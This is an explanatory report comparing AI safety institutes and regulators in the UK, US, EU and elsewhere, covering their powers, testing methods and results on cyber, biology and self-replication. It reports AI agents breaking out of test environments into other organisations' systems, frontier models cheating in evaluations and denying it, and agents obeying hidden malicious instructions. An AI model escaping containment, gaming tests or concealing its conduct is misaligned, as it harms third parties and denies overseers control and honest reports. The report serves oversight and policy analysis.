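Neither CAISSI's director nor anyone from the Commerce Department helps lead the force. Its main safety task so far concerns the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that six companies signed on 29 September. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, and bring in an independent auditor. A board committee at each company is to review compliance.

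Officials and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Hashim and colleagues describe the 31 December date as a deadline set by the Super Intelligence Force, but the accord is voluntary, so a company that misses it breaks no law.

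Four weeks is a short time to find an auditor for a frontier AI company. A careful auditor needs secure access to the models, staff who understand them and an agreement on what to examine. The companies may therefore sign a contract by the deadline and have the audit done much later.

Kupor has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check compliance and take enforcement action. He said the government wouldn't simply "wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. CAISSI would be an obvious body to do the checking, but AP reported in November that the administration had not yet explained how it would monitor the accord. An auditor that is paid by the company and reports to its board is less independent than a public institute, even one with CAISSI's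 problems.

The accord and CAISSI's agreements also involve different sets of companies. The accord's signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISSI but didn't sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it but are not among the five developers whose testing agreements CAISI had announced by May. Meta could therefore have an outside auditor but no announced agreement for the government to test its models.

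In October, the task force declared that developers must report security incidents involving their models. A presidential task force can't create a legal duty for private companies by itself, so enforcing this would require an existing law or a new one.

### The two mandates side by side

| Part of the mandate | UK AISI | US CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministerial decision, no statute; in the Cabinet Office since July 2026 | Departmental decision, no statute; in NIST, part of the Commerce Department |
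| Access | Voluntary; over 30 models tested by late 2025 | Voluntary agreements with five developers; over 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Powers | None to demand models or stop a release | None to demand models or stop a release; the NSA decides which models the June order covers |
| Publication | Research, evaluation software and some results on named models | Reports on particular AI systems stopped by August 2026 |
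| Independence from developers | Needs their goodwill | Needs their goodwill; also serves as industry's contact in government |
| Independence from government | Shares a department with the teams promoting AI in the civil service | No permanent director by November 2026; staff reportedly answer to the White House |
| Annual budget | About $80 million, implied by AP's comparison | $10 million |

Most of the leading developers are American, which gives CAISI an advantage that AISI can't get with more funding. No foreign government can easily keep these developers' models from CAISI, and the US government can put pressure on a reluctant company in many ways. AISI has more money, a permanent director and a record of publishing, but a US government decision could end its early access to the most important models.

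Suppose both institutes discover, two weeks before a launch, that a model gives useful help with making a pathogen. AISI would tell the developer and ministers. The ministers could ask for a delay, but no licensing law lets them order one. CAISSI would tell the developer and the other agencies in its taskforce. The NSA couldn't designate the model on that ground, because the June order concerns cyber ability. The Commerce Department might use export controls to restrict foreigners' access, as it did in June, but Americans could still use the model.

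In both countries the developer would probably make the final decision on whether to launch at home. If it went ahead, AISI could at least publish a general warning, as long as the warning didn't include details that would help anyone make the pathogen. Unless CAISI had started publishing again, Americans might first learn of the problem from the British institute.

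## The EU AI Office and other national institutes compared with the UK and US

The EU's AI Office receives developers' notifications about training compute and can demand access to their models, which neither the British nor the American institute can do. Most other countries have followed Britain and the US in creating bodies without legal powers. South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Australia have institutes that study or test models with developers' cooperation. Canada, France, India and China mainly coordinate or fund work at existing research centres.

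Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with organisations like AISI, often set up with British help. But having an institute doesn't guarantee access to unreleased models. In April 2026, AISI was the only institute outside the United States to receive Mythos for testing.

### The AI Office's legal powers

The AI Office is part of the European Commission rather than a separate agency. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* placed it inside the Commission's technology department, DG CONNECT, and staffed it partly with officials who already worked there. The Commission could reorganise the Office about as easily as Britain moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, but the powers to enforce the rules on AI models come from the AI Act, and only the EU's legislators can repeal them.

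The decision required the Office to develop tools and benchmarks for evaluating models, watch for unforeseen risks and investigate possible violations. It also required it to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and to make the EU more competitive. The Office therefore has the same kind of conflict of interest as its British and American counterparts.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the documents it has already requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. A warning from the Act's scientific panel is one possible reason for a systemic-risk investigation.

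The procedure has several steps:

1. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.
2. The Office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states.
3. The Commission requests access to the model, either through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or by other technical means, including source code. The request must give reasons, a deadline and the possible fines for refusing.
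4. The Office evaluates the model, or the Commission appoints independent experts to do so.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to reduce systemic risk if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can instead accept the provider's own promises to fix the problem and make them binding.

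The Office's remit also covers more kinds of harm than AISI's. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* lists risks to fundamental rights alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. AISI left bias and freedom of speech to others in 2025.

None of these provisions requires a developer to wait for the Office's approval before releasing a model. In the earlier example of a pathogen risk discovered two weeks before a launch, AISI and CAISI could do little more than warn people. The Office could start an evaluation, but it would have trouble finishing in time. Article 92 requires it to consult the AI Board first, and Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Board met on 18 November and expects to meet again in early March. The article doesn't say that the consultation has to happen at a meeting, so the Office could presumably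 do it in writing within days. It would still have to justify its request and give the provider time to respond. The Commission might instead restrict the model without an evaluation, since Article 93 doesn't expressly require one, but it would then have less evidence if the provider went to court.

### How the EU has used its powers since August 2026

Developers have had to notify the European Commission of their most advanced models since August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office held informal talks with developers about how they assessed and reduced risks. On its AI Act help page, the Commission calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and says the Office may use its formal powers when talks aren't enough.

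The Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August, and Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU.

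More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received questions. According to Mondaq, many of the questions concerned copyright and went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. Recipients of the safety questions included developers of some of the most advanced models.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, but CSIS notes that the text of the Act doesn't mandate third-party evaluations. The EU's code of practice does ask for them, with exceptions, and the Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed it. The disagreement would matter most for a developer that hadn't signed.

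#### Questions about the escaped agents

The Commission then asked about the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), it sent both companies further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Uuk adds that the Commission asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

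Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Anthropic, for example, found its three incidents only after reviewing more than 140,000 earlier test runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

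It isn't clear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October, and Hardwareluxx summarises the dispute. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so some experts think it doesn't apply. A Commission official replied that it can apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission also argues that one of the two OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face breach was already public, so OpenAI should already have been assessing and reducing that model's risks.

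In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its anonymous sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

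By then, four months after the powers took effect, there were no reports of the Commission using Article 92 to demand access to a model or Article 93 to restrict one. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case, and regulators normally ask questions first. But the EU's strongest powers remain untested, and the Commission might hesitate to use them against American companies because President Trump has accused the EU of targeting those companies with its technology laws.

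#### Staff and testing capacity

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* that the Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The rest do other work, such as helping European companies adopt AI. AISI has about 100 staff and does not enforce any law.

Politis puts the two units that regulate AI models at 71 people in total and reports that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, which would bring the total to about 111. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If developers offered all of these models in the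 EU, a staff of 111 would have roughly one to three models per person.

The Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a chief scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. It has opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers at AI companies, and firms that build products on other companies' models.

In September the Commission said it was building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this but wouldn't discuss particular models. Until these environments are ready, evaluations would probably depend on the developer's own systems or outside experts.

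The Office is also considering embedded evaluation, in which independent testers work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. In its *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, the European Commission invites experts to a workshop in January 2027. It asks who would be qualified to do this testing, what testers should be able to see and when a developer could delay publication of their findings. The Commission is still asking these basic questions, so a working EU scheme is probably some way off.

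### Institutes that depend on cooperation

#### South Korea

South Korea's institute has a firmer legal basis than AISI or CAISI. The government opened it in November 2024 inside ETRI, a public research institute for electronics and telecommunications. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act now authorises the Minister of Science and ICT to operate an AI safety institute. The institute's tasks include analysing risks, researching evaluation methods and standards, and cooperating with other countries.

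The law says the minister "may" operate the institute, so a future minister could probably close it without changing the law. The ministry, not the institute, has the power to give orders. Companies above the compute threshold submit the results of their risk management to the ministry, which could pass them to the institute but doesn't have to. The ministry is also responsible for promoting the Korean AI industry, so the institute is not independent of industrial policy.

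In June 2026 the institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI. The two will work on a global framework for evaluating AI security and exchange technical information for tests that reflect the Korean language and Korean society, according to IANS's *S. Korea Forges AI Security Alliance with OpenAI* (2026). South Korea was the fourth country to form such a partnership with OpenAI, after the United States, Britain and Japan. The four countries may not have equal access to OpenAI's models, because an agreement to develop tests together does not by itself give a right to test a model before release.

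#### Japan

The Japanese government set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The institute has no statute of its own and can't compel developers to cooperate. Its early publications included guides that companies can use to evaluate and red-team their own AI systems. Much of its work is therefore closer to writing standards than to inspecting particular models.

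Japan and South Korea held their first joint technical workshop on AI safety on 8 and 9 October 2026. Thirty researchers and engineers attended, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*. The Korean side presented its work on multimodal red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour with inputs such as images as well as text. Such a meeting helps two small institutes avoid duplicating work, but it doesn't give either a new model to test.

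#### Singapore

In 2024, Singapore made an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. Being in a university gives the centre some distance from government, but public money funds much of its work. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* describes the institute as helping to develop evaluation tools and common best practices.

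Singapore signed a memorandum with Microsoft on 12 June 2026 to explore ways of testing frontier models and to exchange best practices (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI models*). Concern about Mythos was part of the background, but Anthropic developed Mythos, so a memorandum with Microsoft can't provide access to it.

#### Australia

Australia joined the international network of institutes in 2024, a year before it announced its own. In November 2025 the government said the new institute would begin work in early 2026 within the industry department. It would monitor and test AI systems and advise existing regulators, which would keep the power to act. Its role is much like AISI's, but it started more than two years later, and Australia has little influence over the leading developers.

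### Coordinating bodies and research networks

Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or about C$10 million (roughly US$7 million) a year, not far below the American institute's US$10 million. Much of the money goes to research by outside academics and by the National Research Council, a federal research agency, so the institute funds research as much as it conducts it. Its abbreviation is CAISI, which was also the American institute's until this autumn, so news reports can be confusing.

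Canada and Britain renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises to share information about frontier AI and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Sensitive reports could go through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes both countries, according to the announcement as reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The partnership may be Canada's most practical way to learn about models it can't test itself, but how much it learns will depend largely on what AISI's agreements with developers allow AISI to share.

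France created INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, in early 2025 without setting up a new legal entity. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it. It links four existing organisations: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government office that analyses digital platforms. These organisations have testing expertise, but French developers such as Mistral send their AI Act notifications to the European Commission, not to INESIA.

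India announced its institute in January 2025 as a hub connected to universities and other research centres. The government placed it within the IndiaAI Mission, which also pays for computing power and helps Indian companies build models. The government gave the institute no power over foreign developers. This design is less suited to confidential tests of unreleased models than to research on problems that matter especially in India, such as how models behave in its many languages.

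China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, first appeared publicly in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris. It brings together institutions such as Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and represents them in discussions with foreign institutes. Some of its members test models, but the association has no powers of its own.

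The Chinese government does have such powers, but exercises them through a different body, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Since 2023, companies offering certain generative AI services to the public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the agency. These checks focus on a service's output, including politically sensitive content. China therefore does regulate AI models before release, despite the association's weakness, but the registration is not equivalent to AISI's tests for dangerous abilities.

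### Which testers receive the compute reports

The table compares the bodies by legal basis, access and powers. "None known" means the institute has not publicly shown that it tests leading developers' models before release.

| Body | Type | Legal basis | Pre-release access to leading models | Powers over developers | Receives compute reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Regulator | Commission decision; powers from the AI Act | Can demand access to models covered by the Act; no such demand reported | Information, access, safeguards, withdrawal, fines | Yes |
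| UK AISI | Government laboratory | Ministerial decision | Yes, by agreement | None | No; the UK has no reporting duty |
| US CAISSI | Government laboratory | Departmental decision | Yes, by agreement | None | No; the federal duty ended in 2025 |
| South Korea | Government laboratory | AI Basic Act | None known; works with OpenAI on test methods | None; the ministry can give orders | No; risk-management results go to the ministry |
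| Japan | Government laboratory and standards body | Government decision | None known; has a partnership with OpenAI | None | No |
| Singapore | University laboratory | Government decision | None known | None | No |
| Australia | Government laboratory | Government decision | None known | None | No |
| Canada | Research funder and laboratory | Government decision | None known; may coordinate tests with AISI | None | No |
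| France | Coordinating body | Government decision | None known | None | No; notifications go to the EU AI Office |
| India | Research network | Government programme | None known | None | No |
| China's association | Research network | No statute | None known | None | No |

Only the EU AI Office both receives compute reports and has the power to test models. The UK's AISI and the US's CAISI have the most experience testing unreleased models, but they don't receive the reports.

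A tester that receives compute notifications can plan ahead. In the earlier example, the company had to notify the Commission more than two weeks before training began, so the Office would have the whole training period to prepare suitable tests and hire experts. AISI would learn about the same model only when the developer chose to mention it. AISI also has no official list to check the models it receives against, so it can't be sure that a developer has offered it the most dangerous one.

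The EU's advantage depends on accurate notifications. An open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk, points out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories, who include three civil society groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results. The AI Office is well placed to do this because it receives the compute figures and can inspect the models. If a model with low reported compute performed as well as much larger ones, testers would have reason to ask how the developer calculated the figure.

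### The international network

In November 2024, representatives of nine countries and the EU met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China were not founding members. Members wanted to share research, develop common evaluation methods and help more countries take part.

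In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over its coordination. The new name dropped "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done with their own names. It also describes the network's work more accurately, because its main joint projects have been about how to measure AI systems.

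#### Joint testing exercises

For the first exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone could download. They examined its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent information that was not in a text it had been given. They found that small differences in how they tested and hosted the model could change the results. A government comparing two institutes' scores could therefore mistake a difference in method for a difference between models.

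In early 2025, Singapore and Japan led the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards worked in ten languages, including Japanese, Korean, Malay, Swahili and Telugu. The participants translated harmful requests and had both people and an AI model judge the responses. They found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and that the AI judge wasn't always reliable, so people still had to check its decisions.

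The International Network's third joint exercise tested agents, AI programs that plan and carry out tasks using tools. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered cyberattacks. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyberattack tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The participants focused more on methodological problems than on ranking the models.

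Agents' test results depend especially heavily on the rules of the test. If an agent has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task on each independent attempt, it will usually fail when allowed one attempt, but with ten attempts it has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of succeeding at least once.

#### What the network cannot do

The network has no treaty, inspectors or authority over developers, so it can't require a company to provide a model. An institute that receives a model confidentially can't share it with other members unless the developer agrees. Joint exercises therefore work best with models that are already available. They help improve methods but are much less useful for giving early warning about a particular model.

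Members of the network also have no way to settle disputes over access. In September 2026, one member restricted another when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI. Britain resolved this through direct talks with Washington.

Some governments want stronger international arrangements. In September, Singapore's prime minister and 21 other leaders signed a statement that called for mandatory testing before release, common standards and shared reports of serious incidents, but did not establish any of them. According to CNA, the leaders also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could enable verification and convene governments when AI systems reached certain capabilities.

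In November, Canada, France and four other countries joined ten AI companies in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, agreed to allow some independent testing of their models and to give early warnings. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

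### What a country without a frontier developer gains

Britain is the best example of what a country without a major AI developer can achieve. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes it as having none, although Google DeepMind, owned by an American company, has its headquarters in London. AISI tests models from several leading companies and was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. It got this access by hiring good researchers early and being useful to developers. Smaller institutes will find this hard to copy, because each extra request for early access takes up a developer's time and adds another place from which secrets could leak.

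An institute can still do valuable work by testing public models in local languages. Developers have less reason to test thoroughly in languages with few customers. Suppose a model refuses 98% of 1,000 dangerous requests in English but only 90% of them in Korean. It would answer 20 in English and 100 in Korean, and a developer that tested only in English would miss the difference. The second joint exercise suggests that gaps of some size exist, and local researchers are better placed to find them.

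Open-weight models are also useful to study, because an institute needs no agreement with the developer and can examine them on its own computers for as long as it likes. These models matter to every country because criminals can run them without a company monitoring their use. An institute can't recall a dangerous open-weight model, but it can warn hospitals, banks and the police about what the model can do.

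A government also needs technical staff who can judge evidence from others. When a developer claims that its model is safe, or AISI passes on a worrying result, someone has to decide whether a ministry should buy the model or a power company should change its defences. Officials without technical staff would have to rely on the developer or a foreign government. A country would also need these staff to make use of the Paris call, because a company's promise to allow independent testing helps little if nobody in the country is qualified to do it.

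Countries can get these benefits without each building its own version of AISI. Skilled testers are scarce, and a dozen small institutes running the same English-language tests on the same public models would add very little. A country with a small budget would probably do better to specialise in its own languages and critical systems and share the rest of the work with its neighbours. EU members already share the AI Office, which has legal powers that few of them could use effectively against a large American developer on their own.

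## How institutes measure growing capability

An institute tracks growing capability by giving successive models the same tests and comparing the results. Officials can learn from these tests how long a hacking task a model can finish alone, which they can't learn from a FLOP figure. But the results depend heavily on how the testers set up the test.

### From a risk to a trend

The institute first chooses a risk to test for, because officials couldn't learn what to prepare for from a general test of intelligence. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, effects on society and developers' safeguards.

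Testers then turn the risk into tasks they can score. The simplest are questions or small hacking puzzles that software marks automatically. Harder tasks require a model to write a laboratory procedure or an agent to work its way through a simulated company network. Ghanem (2025) explained in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute began building its own simulated networks because public puzzles were too simple and rarely included defenders watching for an attack.

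AISI interprets models' scores by comparing them with human performance. It put its biology and chemistry questions to people with PhDs or similar experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. For hacking tasks, it measures how long an expert needs. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it timed people on just over a third of these tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

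Each model then attempts the tasks several times with the same tools and budget. To track cyber capability over the long term, AISI uses a simple agent program and allows 2.5 million tokens per task. If the budget grew every year, nobody could tell how much of an improvement came from the models.

Finally, the institute fits a curve to the results of the best models at each date. AISI uses an exponential curve, which has a constant doubling time:

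H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the length of task the best model could complete at the start, H(t) is the length after t months, and d is the doubling time in months.

### What an 80% time horizon means

A model's 80% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take an expert. AISI adopted this approach from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

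Suppose a model solves half of the tasks that take an expert 80 minutes, and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. Its chance of solving a task of t minutes is then 80 / (80 + t):

| Time an expert needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 20 minutes | 80% |
| 80 minutes | 50% |
| 320 minutes | 20% |

This model has an 80% horizon of 20 minutes and a 50% horizon of 80 minutes, so two institutes could publish figures for it that differ fourfold and both be right. The 80% figure is more useful for judging whether a model can work unsupervised, while an attacker who can easily retry may care more about the 50% figure.

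AISI estimated an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning the model is expected to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The expert's time is a measure of the task's difficulty, and the model may take more or less time. AISI said the estimate holds only for tasks like those it tested and a budget of 2.5 million tokens.

### The cyber trend from 2025 to 2026

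In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. The horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 a year at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. A horizon of 16 minutes would take 39 months to reach an eight-hour working day at the slower rate and 23 months at the faster one.

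The February estimate doesn't depend on any one model. AISI recalculated it with each model left out in turn and got between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks imply 4.2 months over a similar period. This agreement makes it less likely that AISI's choice of tasks produced the acceleration, although both organisations tested many of the same models with much the same method.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't measure how much better, because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth after AISI removed the token limit.

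Six tasks are a small sample. A model that could solve only 61% of all hacking tasks of that length would still have about a 5% chance of solving all six tasks picked at random. AISI said in May that it didn't know whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

### Attacks on simulated networks

A real intrusion involves many steps in sequence, and a model that can do each step separately may still fail to complete the sequence. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of machines. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to take over a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

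In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, forty times the limit in the time-horizon tests, and performance was still improving as the models approached that budget.

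AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved after further training. It completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier checkpoint. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference. If two equally capable checkpoints had nine successes between them, the newer one would lead by at least this much about 18% of the time. A second range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of improvement, because the newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier one never completed it.

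Neither range had active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the models. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after being given access to them.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved it.

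Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The five hours cited in many headlines was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

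AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Larger budgets, better tools or a human guide could improve them. But a network configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, which made the test easier than AISI had intended. The runs therefore provide little evidence about whether the models could have got in from outside. AISI plans to correct the error and test both starting positions.

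The range also had automatic protection software, but nobody was watching for intruders. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity authority, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

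### Biology and self-replication

By 2025 the best models scored up to about 61% on AISI's biology questions, 60% higher than the PhD baseline. Answering questions is very different from doing laboratory work, so AISI also runs uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who don't. In one study, non-experts wrote plans for a virology procedure. Those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who had only the internet.

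Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times more likely to succeed with AI, but the 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a 54% success rate with AI, which is 2.7 times as high and would still be a large effect. A feasible plan also doesn't mean that the person could carry it out.

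Self-replication means that an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps running there without human help. AISI tests models on simplified versions of the abilities this requires, and their success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These tests don't measure a model's overall chance of replicating itself, which could be much lower. If replication took five independent steps and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all five about 8% of the time. In late 2025, AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate without being told to.

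### The US institute's reports on Chinese models

CAISI's published evaluations of named models have focused on Chinese developers, as President Trump's AI Action Plan directed. The first, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking than the best DeepSeek model.

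The security gap was wider. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on it were 12 times more likely than those based on American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

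In December 2025 CAISI reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On one set of hacking tasks, both models scored 40%, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, the institute combined nine benchmarks from five fields with a method designed for school examinations. The method estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the chance of success is:

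p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI scores models' ability in points, and a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success on a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times DeepSeek V4's odds. On tasks where DeepSeek V4 succeeds half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

A few of the underlying scores show where the difference lies:

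| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| Moving software to another programming language (unpublished tasks) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (mostly unpublished) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| School mathematics competition | 100% | 92% | 97% |

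CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose had implied a lag of about two months. Developers can choose tests that suit their models, and published questions can end up in training data, so results on unpublished tasks are more convincing.

The two institutes' estimates of the lag also vary by subject. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, performed about as well overall as an American model released six months earlier, but in hacking it matched one released four months earlier. AISI put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 four to seven months behind the best closed models on its own cyber tasks. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

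In July the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights anyone would soon be able to download. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and finished the range once in ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. Mythos Preview had first completed the range three months earlier.

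Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put the first of these reports to political use, saying it showed that "American AI dominates". CAISI's later methods give some protection against bias. For DeepSeek V4, it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of the developer's own scores to check its set-up. It also reported a result unfavourable to American companies, that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. But the reports contain no comparable public account of dangers in new American models, and CAISI has since stopped publishing evaluations of particular systems.

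### Agents that act outside their instructions

In July 2026, AISI also reported unprompted cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. All five frontier models it checked had cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

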